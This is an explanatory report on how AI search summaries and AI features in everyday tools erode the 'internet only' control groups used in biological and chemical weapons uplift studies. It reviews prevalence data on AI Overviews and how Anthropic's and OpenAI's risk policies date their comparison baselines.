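# How the no-AI baseline drifts as search engines and tools absorb AI

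## What a no-AI baseline is and why it moves

A no-AI baseline is a reference point meant to show what people can do without modern generative AI, which is software that writes text or code on request. AI companies, governments and independent researchers use one when they assess whether an AI model would help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. Much dangerous information was public before chatbots existed, so a model that can recite some of it may add nothing. It is more useful to measure how much further people get with the model than without it. People working without the model have usually had the ordinary internet, which now includes a good deal of AI.

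Suppose a researcher tells a participant to use the internet but no AI. In the summer of 2023, the participant types a question into Google and gets a list of links. Google already had an AI version of the results page, the Search Generative Experience, but Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI* announced it as an experiment for US users, in English only. People had to join a waitlist and then opt in (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023, *3 new ways generative AI can help you search*), so someone who had not gone looking for it would not have seen it.

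In late 2026 the participant gets the same instruction and types the same question. The top of the page may now show an AI Overview, an answer written by one of Google's language models, with links for further reading. The general term for such an answer is AI search summary. The research firm Similarweb found one on 43% of searches, up from 15% a year earlier, according to TechNews' *Google 從「網路入口」變「終點站」，AI 搜尋繼續改變上網方式* (2026). Users cannot turn the feature off, according to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. They can click a "Web" filter that leaves only text links, but only after running the search, when the summary may already have appeared.

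As of August, Google's AI summary opens fully expanded on some desktop searches, with a box marked "Ask anything" (Kerns, 2026, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*). This pushes the ordinary results down the page (Schwartz, 2026, *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*). The box leads to AI Mode, where a Gemini model splits the question into many searches, writes a single answer and takes follow-up questions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). Most people would consider that a chatbot. Since November, a button in the search box on Google's home page has switched between AI Mode and ordinary search (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*).

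It is hard to say whether a participant who reads the AI summary has broken the rule, since she did not open a chatbot and had no setting to turn the summary off. Another equally honest participant might scroll past it, and a third might happen to phrase the query so that no summary appears. All three have done what the researcher asked, but with different amounts of AI help. The phrase "internet only" in the published methods would describe all three, as well as the participant from 2023.

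### Uplift and its point of comparison

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this, usually by giving the model to one randomly chosen group and not to another. Despite the name, not every such study finds an improvement (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026).

Suppose 100 people try a demanding planning task with only the internet, and 20 succeed. Another 100 try it with the internet and an AI model, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio. The first group is called an internet-only control because its members may use search and websites but no AI models.

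Suppose the experiment is repeated three years later with the same model. The control group now reads AI search summaries, and 26 of the 100 succeed. Assuming the summaries add nothing to what the model already provides, the group with the model still scores 30. The uplift has shrunk to 4 points, or a ratio of about 1.15, because the control group improved.

The rise from 20 to 26 is baseline drift, a change over time in what people can do under a condition that keeps the same name. The AI help behind it is called leakage, whether participants read a search summary in good faith or secretly open a chatbot. Drift can also have other causes. For example, a better public database would raise the control group's results.

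Decisions depend on these differences. A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards, such as tighter security or filters on dangerous requests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for risks they would regard as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend distinguishing a "minimal" increase in risk from a "substantial" one by comparing it with "appropriate base cases".

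This increase is marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. In the invented example, 30 in 100 people succeed with the model's help in both cases, but the model adds 10 percentage points over the earlier internet and 4 over the later one, so someone has to decide which baseline is appropriate.

### Control condition and baseline

Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control condition from a baseline. A control condition is the comparison group within one study, which lets researchers attribute a difference in success to the model. A baseline is a reference point for interpreting the size of an uplift and comparing it across studies or over time.

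"No AI" poses different problems for control groups and thresholds. A control group is no longer clearly AI-free if some AI reaches it despite researchers' intent to withhold it. Filters, locked-down computers and monitoring can reduce that exposure. A threshold can have an unclear point of comparison, which even a perfect control group would not fix.

Suppose the later experiment had used laptops that removed every summary, so that 20 people succeeded again. The researchers would have a clean estimate of 10 points over an internet without AI. No experiment can settle whether the company's threshold refers to that internet, which no longer matches what an ordinary user sees, or to the one an attacker would actually have, because that is a question of policy.

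A fixed-date baseline always uses the tools of a particular year, such as 2023, for comparison. A current baseline uses whatever tools are available at the time of the assessment, including AI. The tools of a past year get harder to recreate over time, while a current baseline can rise with each new model. A rising baseline allows risk creep, in which total risk grows through many steps that are each too small to trigger action.

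### How AI gets in

AI reaches an internet-only group through search summaries, AI features in ordinary tools, and web pages written with AI. The summaries are the easiest to deal with because they appear in a known place on the page and the Web filter removes them.

Tools are harder to police because word processors, document readers, translation services and code editors now draft, summarise and answer questions, and a participant may not think of this as using AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a control group might well have some tool that "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". The example was programming, where people already had autocomplete before Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Researchers who ban AI have to decide which of these tools count, and two teams could reasonably decide differently.

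AI-written pages are the hardest case. Search engines list them as ordinary links, so the Web filter doesn't remove them, and readers often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote them. A proctor could watch every screen for the whole session, see no AI tool in use, and still miss them.

### The studies of early 2024

The first biological uplift studies took place when search engines and other tools had absorbed very little AI. RAND, an American research organisation, released one in January 2024 (*Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, RAND newsletter, 25 January 2024). In that study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 main teams of three to play attackers and plan an attack on paper. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two others also had a language model. The teams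 had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

Eight experts then rated the plans' feasibility on a 9-point scale. Plans from teams with a model averaged 0.22 points lower than those from internet-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). With only four internet-only teams, the study could detect a difference of about one point, but not one much smaller. Walsh (2024) also objected that a test of planning may not support RAND's conclusion about the risk of an attack.

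The RAND team restricted participants to English-language sources and barred the dark web and printed material. Its restrictions did not mention AI in search results, but there was little need for them to. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and the chat excerpts in the report from August and September, when Google's AI results were still an opt-in experiment.

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) six days after RAND's newsletter. The study had 100 participants, 50 of them biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI wanted to measure risk as "improvement over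 existing resources", which is the same as marginal risk, and it used the internet as the existing resource.

OpenAI warned participants in the "internet only" control group that any use of generative AI would disqualify them. Its examples included Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the Search Generative Experience. A proctor in the room watched the experts' screens. But a one-sentence instruction could be enough to rule out AI use, because participants had to go out of their way to reach the AI.

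Both teams also used the word "baseline" for their control groups. This made no difference at the time, because people in the control group had much the same internet as everybody outside the study, so one group could serve as both the control and the reference point for judging risk.

On 14 May 2024, about three and a half months after the two studies appeared, Google began rolling out AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, expected them to reach more than a billion people by the end of that year. A team that repeated OpenAI's study today with the original wording would arguably have to disqualify people for reading an AI Overview at the top of an ordinary results page.

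### What practitioners reported in 2025

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had completed an uplift study or were running one, out of 53 they approached. They found candidates through published studies and interviewees' suggestions. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes and covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. Six studies were on biology or biological risk, and seven tried to gauge worst-case misuse. The research teams did not expect to publish three of the studies, for proprietary or security reasons, which is a good reason to use interviews here.

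Nine methodological challenges emerged from the transcripts, including the choice of control condition. The practitioners said that control conditions vary widely. Some studies allow the control group basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. In their view, the choice is difficult because a language model adds to the many tools people already use rather than replacing a single one, and many of those tools now contain AI themselves. It is therefore no longer obvious which tools the control group should keep when the researcher takes away "the AI".

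Paskov and colleagues consider this an old experimental problem for which the standard remedies are no longer adequate. They class it as a threat to construct validity, because the control group may not represent the situation the researchers want to compare against. They treat AI use by the control group as a separate problem, because it undermines the causal estimate even when the researchers chose the right comparison. A participant with a browser can open a chatbot in seconds. One interviewee contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, in which a patient in the control group probably cannot get the drug.

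Sixteen interviews cannot establish how large the problem is. The researchers did not measure how much AI had reached any control group, and the ratings are their own judgement. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, which is a real gap because those companies set many of the thresholds. But the interviewees had first-hand experience of designing the experiments, and they described the difficulty a year before Google began to expand its summaries on the desktop.

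Paskov and colleagues warn that an outdated baseline can produce comparisons that no longer match realistic conditions. One interviewee doubted that even the same participants would give comparable results if tested again six months later, because they would have become more familiar with language models. The same interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem: if the baseline rises gradually, a large increase in what people can do may never show up as a large uplift.

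## How much AI an ordinary search contains and what it changes

In the weeks after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, they appeared in roughly one search in ten. By the summer of 2026, they appeared in a little under half. These figures are reasonable for everyday searches, but estimates for 2026 alone range from 14% to 97%, mostly because researchers used different queries. Estimating how much AI a control group encountered therefore requires choosing the set of queries most like that group's own searches.

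### The share of searches with a summary

Most of the numbers come from companies that sell software to search marketers. One of them, BrightEdge, reported in mid-2024 that the share of queries with AI results had dropped from 11%, though Google criticised its method (Peters, *Google's AI results are showing up less frequently, a study found*). Semrush (2025), a competitor, checked more than 10 million search phrases and found summaries on 6.5% of them in January 2025, 24.6% in July and 15.7% in November. Google seems to have expanded the feature quickly and then cut it back. If one uplift study ran in July and another in November, both could truthfully report an "internet only" control group in 2025, but the July group would probably have seen more AI.

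Two organisations measured how often searches produced an AI summary in March 2025. Semrush used a list of phrases and found a rate of 13.1% for US desktop searches, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews now show on 13% of searches*. Pew Research Center looked at searches made by a panel of American adults and found 18%. A list of phrases tends to leave out the long, unusual questions that only one person ever types, and those are the most likely to get a summary. In Pew's data, 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more.

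Three 2026 estimates of the share of Google searches that trigger an AI summary agree fairly well. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded US volunteers' everyday searches in January and February and found that 42% triggered one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives July figures of 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush.

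Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found a much lower rate in the same country in March and April, with summaries for 13.7% of 55,393 queries. The queries came from Google's public lists of trending searches, and half were about sport, where only 9.8% produced a summary. The rate was 39.9% for science, 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 84.3% for questions beginning with "how". Somebody working through an unfamiliar technical problem asks a lot of "how" questions, so the 13.7% average would badly understate how often they see a summary.

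The highest figures come from narrower or hand-picked sets. Peec AI's *How often Google AI Overviews appears* gives 86.7% for 500,000 prompts in April 2026, many of them commercial. Semrush also tracks a panel of 400 US shopping-style phrases, such as product comparisons and reviews. Coverage on that panel rose from 45.75% in September 2025 to 88% in August 2026, according to *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds* (Rijo, 2026). The panel doesn't cover biology, but it is the cleanest evidence of change over time because its phrases stay the same from month to month.

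*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports the highest figure, 97.0% of 499 English queries on Google. That is seven times the rate that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found on the same search engine in the same year, and drift over a few months is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Agarwal and Sen found 42% where an earlier study had found 67%, and they attributed this smaller gap to the earlier study's curated queries.

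Coverage can also change overnight. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that the daily share of brand-name searches with an AI summary stayed near 27% for most of September 2026, jumped to 90.5% on the 27th and then remained above 80%. Southern (2026), in *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*, described the same spread in October. A study that ran through that week would have had two different control conditions, at least for searches that named a product or company.

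The rate also varies by location. In Peec AI's April data, it was 76% inside the European Union, 90.3% outside it and zero in France. A control group in Paris that month would have had something close to the Google of 2023, at least on this feature.

| When | Source | Queries | Country | Share with a summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2024 | BrightEdge, in Peters | The firm's tracked queries | Not stated | Falling from 11% |
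| Jan 2025 | Semrush | Over 10 million phrases | US, desktop | 6.5% |
| Mar 2025 | Semrush, in Search Engine Land | Over 10 million phrases | US, desktop | 13.1% |
| Mar 2025 | Pew Research Center | Searches by a panel of adults | US | 18% |
| Jul 2025 | Semrush | Over 10 million phrases | Not stated | 24.6% |
| Nov 2025 | Semrush | Over 10 million phrases | Not stated | 15.7% |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | Agarwal and Sen | 70,132 searches by volunteers | US, desktop | 42% |
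| Mar–Apr 2026 | Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | 55,393 trending queries | US | 13.7% |
| Apr 2026 | Peec AI | 500,000 prompts, many commercial | Several | 86.7% |
| Jul 2026 | Similarweb and Semrush, in Search Engine Roundtable | Each firm's own data | Not stated | 43% and 48% |
| Aug 2026 | Semrush, in Rijo | 400 fixed commercial phrases | US, desktop | 88% |
| Sep 2026 (published) | *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | 499 English queries | Not stated | 97.0% |
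| 27 Sep 2026 | DemandSphere | Searches with a brand name | Not stated | 90.5% |

### AI Mode, new models and other search engines

AI Mode made up only 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data in October 2026, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). Its users now stay longer, though, and the average number of prompts per session has more than doubled since January. Google's own count was more than a billion monthly users worldwide by May, with queries more than doubling every quarter since launch, according to *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026). A monthly user may have opened AI Mode only once, so the share of searches is the better guide to how much a control group uses it.

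Since January 2026, people have been able to go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode (Google, *Just ask anything*). In May, Google redesigned the search box itself, and NPR (2026) noted that all users would get the same one. In November, Google began showing the full summary on every search for a definition, without requiring a click on "Show more" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*). Novices look up more terms than experts do, so this last change probably exposes them to more AI, and many uplift studies recruit novices.

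On other queries, a participant who scrolls early may see less AI text, because Google cancels a summary's automatic expansion if the user has already started to scroll, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026).

Summaries differ in quality, which the percentages so far do not measure. According to PPC Land, AI Mode started on a version of Gemini 2.0 and moved to Gemini 2.5 in May 2025, Gemini 3 Flash that December and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported that Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode in November 2026 and also gave it the hardest AI Overview questions. A control group could therefore see summaries on the same share of searches in October and December 2026 and still get better answers in December.

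Researchers will find it hard to reconstruct afterwards which model answered a participant's search. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* that AI Mode no longer displays the name of the model that is answering, and that people who pay for Google's Pro plan get a different one, Gemini 4 Carbon. A screen recording would show the text a participant read but not which model wrote it. If participants sign in with their own Google accounts, two members of the same control group may be reading answers from different models.

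The amount of AI in a search varies widely between search engines. In the audit that found 97% on Google, the Chinese search engine Baidu showed an AI summary on 82.0% of 500 Chinese queries but only 4.0% of 500 English ones. DuckDuckGo offers a version of its search without AI, and some young users have moved to it, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. "Web search" in a methods section is therefore about as vague as "internet only" unless the researchers name the search engine, the language and the country.

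### AI-written pages and AI inside everyday tools

A participant who ignores every AI summary may still read AI-written pages. For its 2025 study *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through a commercial AI detector made by Surfer. The share of new articles labelled as mostly AI-written reached about half by late 2024, then levelled off.

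In Graphite's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which people must have written, and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. If those rates held everywhere, a measured share of 50% would mean a true share of about 48%. They probably don't, because raw GPT-4o output is easy to detect. Nobody knows how often the detector misses text from newer models or text that a person has edited.

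Estimates of how much of the web is "AI-written" depend more on the definition than on the detector. The search-software company Ahrefs examined 900,000 new English pages in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. Readers also don't see all new pages equally often. Graphite found that about 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's results were human-written, presumably because much AI text is low-grade marketing copy that few people see. Ordinary search links therefore expose readers to some AI text, but much less than "half the web" suggests. Neither study examined technical biology or chemistry separately.

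AI has also been added to the software people use alongside search. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the ordinary household subscriptions for Word and Excel. In September Google began building Gemini into desktop Chrome for US users, where it can answer questions about the page on screen and other open tabs. A participant who opens a long scientific paper in Chrome and takes notes in Word has an assistant available in both, without visiting a chatbot's website.

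Scientific databases are a more awkward case, because at least one contained AI output before anyone had run an uplift study. In 2022 UniProt, the main public catalogue of protein sequences, began using a Google language model called ProtNLM to suggest names for tens of millions of uncharacterised proteins. A researcher who wanted a completely AI-free internet would have to go back further than 2023 or decide that this kind of AI doesn't count. The second option seems sensible, since a predicted protein name is very different from an assistant that explains what to do next, but the researcher should record the decision.

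### What people do when the summary disappears

Agarwal and Sen's field experiment is the best evidence on how an AI summary changes a search. In January 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed an extension that recorded their searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks, and they earned a bonus for keeping it installed. In their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen aimed for about 1,500 participants, but 1,065 took part.

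The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group (396 people) used Google as normal. The extension deleted every AI Overview for the second group (374 people) and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the third group (295 people) to AI Mode whenever they searched.

On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it, so the summaries cut clicks to other websites by 38%. With the summary visible, 72% of searches ended without any such click, compared with 54% when it was hidden. On searches that triggered no summary, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked almost the same number of outside links per search (0.63 and 0.66). This is good evidence that the summary caused the difference, rather than some other effect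 of the extension.

Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Hiding a summary in that position raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding one lower down made no difference (0.68 and 0.69), although Google may choose the lower position for different kinds of query. The effect was also stronger among older people and among those who had said they were comfortable with AI tools. People in both arms searched about as often.

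At the end, both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. More than 95% of each group had either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. This is encouraging for researchers who want to remove summaries from a control group, since participants are unlikely to notice the change or miss the summaries.

People left the AI Mode arm at a much higher rate, and many of the others installed browser extensions that forced Google back to plain web links. Agarwal and Sen counted the first such search as dropping out. Those who remained rated their searches around 3 out of 5 and clicked on 0.36 outside links per search, compared with 0.52 for the normal Google group across all its searches. Because the people who disliked AI Mode had mostly gone, Agarwal and Sen treat these numbers as exploratory and suspect that the average user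 would have been even less happy. The dropouts also show that participants will get around a search condition they dislike. They did so here to avoid AI, while a control group in an uplift study would be tempted to do so to use it.

The draft is preliminary, but other data on clicks are mostly consistent with it. In *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*, Tech Newsday (2026) reported that 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in early 2026, up from 60% in 2024. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which uses searches from March 2025, links a summary to roughly half the odds of a click on short keyword queries. It also links summaries to shorter browsing sessions, though this link was much weaker when the query was a question.

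Semrush, the exception, followed search phrases that gained an AI summary during 2025 and found that the share of searches without a click fell slightly, from 33.75% to 31.53%. A before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed in those months, so the randomised result deserves more weight.

### Whether the searcher does better

Click counts don't show whether a search succeeded. Agarwal and Sen set no task and marked no answers, so their experiment cannot show whether people with summaries learned more or worked faster than people without them. Reading only the summary saves time when it is correct, but when it is wrong, the reader loses the chance to notice the mistake on the source page.

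Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery broke 7,491 AI summaries into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages the summary cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these (7.0% of the total) did not appear in the sources, which doesn't make them false, while the other 4.1% contradicted a source or rested on sources that disagreed. Human checkers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled claims. Nearly 30% of the websites the summaries cited were absent from the first page of ordinary results, so a summary can show a participant information that she would not have found by reading down the links.

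AI summaries also shift opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes towards their position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Summaries that stressed benefits had a larger effect on people who knew little about the topic. This matters for a novice control group because people who can't judge a technical claim may be the most likely to accept whatever comes first on the page. However, the participants read only one prepared page and had no problem to solve.

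In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people research and compare products with either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. People using the language-model tool finished faster and made fewer queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool was right, but they tended to follow it when it was wrong.

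*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from AI-written syntheses reported shallower knowledge than people who worked through links, and then wrote thinner and less original advice.

These results don't show whether AI summaries raise or lower a control group's score on a long technical task. A faster start would raise it, but shallow understanding and misplaced trust could lower it, especially if the task takes weeks and small errors have serious consequences. The rise from 20 to 26 successes in the earlier invented example assumed that summaries help. They are more likely to help than hurt, because a quick and mostly correct answer is usually useful, but no published experiment has compared ordinary search with and without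 summaries on work that resembles an uplift study.

### Technical queries and how to measure them

Nearly all the prevalence figures describe shopping, sport, news and everyday curiosity. An uplift study needs the rate for technical biology and chemistry, which could be quite different. Google says it holds summaries back on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics", as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery note, but it does not publish its criteria. Ahrefs found rates from 1% to 60% for different kinds of search phrase in a set of 146 million results pages, so an overall average is a poor guide to the rate for any one subject.

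Harmless technical queries may get more AI summaries than average. Science had the highest rate of any industry in Semrush's data for November 2025, at 26%, and the second highest in the trending queries of 2026. Technical questions also tend to be long and specific, which raises the rate in every dataset that reports length. However, the trending science queries date from weeks that included the launch of Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, so many of them were probably about the launch rather than laboratory methods.

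AI summaries may be less common for openly weapons-related queries. In the same data, only 7.5% of politics queries returned one, which fits Google's stated caution, but 26.6% of health queries did, so the caution is uneven. If Google filters queries by how dangerous they appear, a participant's most alarming searches may return plain links, while her routine searches, which are probably much of what she needs, return summaries.

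A small repeated audit could replace these guesses. It would run a fixed set of harmless technical queries on set dates and record what the search engine shows. Semrush's shopping panel already works this way, and *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) did something similar for baby care and pregnancy. Around 400 queries would be enough. They could cover textbook molecular biology, general chemistry, common laboratory equipment, statistics, and the use of sequence databases and literature search. Each topic should appear both as keywords and as a question, since phrasing can change how often AI content appears by a factor of several. Including some everyday queries would let the results be compared with the published figures.

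Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery have published code that does most of what is needed to audit search results for AI summaries. Their crawler opens a fresh browser with no history for each query, from one location in Virginia, and types the words at a human pace. It looks for the visible "AI Overview" label and icon, because Google keeps changing the underlying page code. It then expands the summary and saves the text, the cited links and the ordinary results. An audit for uplift studies should add the countries where the control groups are, a second search engine and some runs from a signed-in account.

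For each query the auditors would record:

- whether a summary appeared, where it sat and whether it opened in full without a click
- whether the page offered a follow-up box that leads to AI Mode
- the complete text, along with the model's name if Google has announced it
- an expert's mark for whether the summary answered the question correctly, and another for whether the first few links did

The last item matters most and takes the most labour. A summary that repeats the top link barely helps the control group, while one that correctly combines five sources might save an afternoon. Grading only a random quarter of the queries would reduce the work. Saving the pages would also let later auditors regrade the old answers by a newer standard.

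Running the same queries each time makes change easier to detect. Suppose that between two dates 60 of the 400 queries gain a summary and 20 lose one, a net rise of 10 percentage points. The margin of error on that rise is about 4 points either way. It would be about 7 points if each run used a new random set of queries and the share with a summary were near one half. Quarterly runs would show the trend, but a team that is collecting data for a study should run the set every day, because the jump in September 2026 happened from one day to the next.

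Researchers can't learn how Google's filter treats dangerous queries by testing harmless ones, and publishing a list of dangerous queries would be a bad idea. If the control group's computers log each results page, the study team can instead count how many of the participants' real searches showed an AI summary and publish only the percentage. Other researchers could then compare that percentage with the fixed audit from the same week to see whether searches in a misuse scenario show AI summaries more or less often than ordinary technical searches.

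## What company policies and laws compare a model against

An uplift study can show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold only if its control group has roughly the same tools as the threshold's baseline. Researchers therefore need to check that baseline before they decide which tools to block for the control group. Some companies use the tools of a particular year as the baseline, and others use whatever exists now. Some include other AI models, some exclude them, and several leave this unspecified.

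The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed its members' practices and described two approaches. A "static historical standard" compares a model against a baseline from a fixed date, such as 2023, while a marginal risk assessment compares it against a current baseline. The Forum called the choice between them an open question.

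Companies may also use different baselines for two decisions. They first decide whether a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards and, if it is, whether those safeguards are good enough for release. An uplift study mostly informs the first decision. Competitors' models often matter only for the second. Some developers may relax their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model without them.

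### Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in May 2025. Its lower weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". Anthropic assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

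This is the fixed 2023 baseline that the Forum reported. It is ambiguous because the online resources of 2023 included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's own Claude. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it wanted to measure risk "relative to the world in 2023" to understand how much risk current frontier models were creating. That could mean a world with the chatbots of 2023 or, since the aim was to find out what such models add, a world with none. Anthropic admitted in the same footnote that the comparison was hard to make in practice.

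Anthropic defined the higher threshold in version 2.2, for help to state weapons programmes, by skill and gave no date. A model would cross it by bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed team.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Both concern models that can "significantly help" somebody, but neither specifies a date or a list of tools to compare the models with, so a researcher testing a model against either threshold would have to choose the baseline.

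Anthropic has since restored the date, but only for novel weapons. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. With its help, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote to "otherwise", Anthropic gives the example of a world in which people have no AI newer than the best models of 2023. Anthropic probably added this in version 3.3, since Anthropic (2026) lists a revision of the threshold in May and the company recorded no further change to it in July.

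This baseline includes AI from any developer. Under this footnote, the people who had access to GPT-4 in OpenAI's January 2024 study would be the control group.

In this threshold, Anthropic also compares the model with a person, so a faithful test would need one team with the new model and another with both a 2023 model and a world-leading specialist. Ordinary uplift studies have no specialist in either group, so they can show that the model helps but not that it replaces the specialist.

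Shorter versions of this wording can be misleading. Anthropic's safety report on the model Claude Opus 4.8 compares it against a well-resourced team "without access to frontier models", with the best models of 2023 given in brackets as an example. Readers could take these to be models the team has or models it lacks. Only the policy's footnote makes clear that the team has them.

Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, so it didn't have to build that control group. It reasoned that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already stayed below the threshold. One of the tests compared the model with 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has assessed since 2018. Their tools presumably changed a good deal over those years, so their scores don't reflect the tools of 2023 in particular.

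The missing date now matters less in practice for known weapons, because Anthropic already applies the corresponding protections by default to new models at the public frontier. It doesn't need an uplift result to trigger them.

### OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses an earlier date. A model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches this level.

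ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a control group that fits this wording has no chatbot and no AI search summaries. Developers could already use GPT-3 in 2021, and DeepMind had released AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, so the baseline would not be strictly AI-free. But GPT-3 was too unreliable to help much with a long technical task, so in practice the baseline is close to no generative AI. "Unlimited access" is harder to match because it could include subscription journals and paid databases, which a control group with an ordinary browser may not have.

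OpenAI's High threshold excludes frontier AI from the baseline only by implication, but its criteria for which risks to track do so explicitly. One of the five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, "but without access to frontier AI".

The document uses the 2021 date for only some thresholds. The "Critical" threshold in biology and chemistry has no comparison date. It covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can carry out the whole process without human help. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with what it was in 2024.

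When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The Forum's survey entry on OpenAI covers this provision for marginal risk but not the 2021 baseline date. Someone who relied on the survey alone might therefore give the control group access to rival chatbots, which would be wrong for the High threshold.

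OpenAI sometimes leaves the date out. Its system card *ChatGPT agent* describes the High threshold as whether a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The omission did not matter in that case, because OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it crossed the threshold. But researchers who copied this wording into a study plan would leave out the baseline.

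OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, contains two baselines. Tier 2 for weapons risks repeats the High threshold, including its comparison with the tools of 2021. Tier 1 includes models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", with no date. The two tiers were compatible when search engines returned links. Now that language models write many of the answers, a new model could offer little more than a search engine, which suggests Tier 1, but far more than the tools of 2021, which suggests Tier 2.

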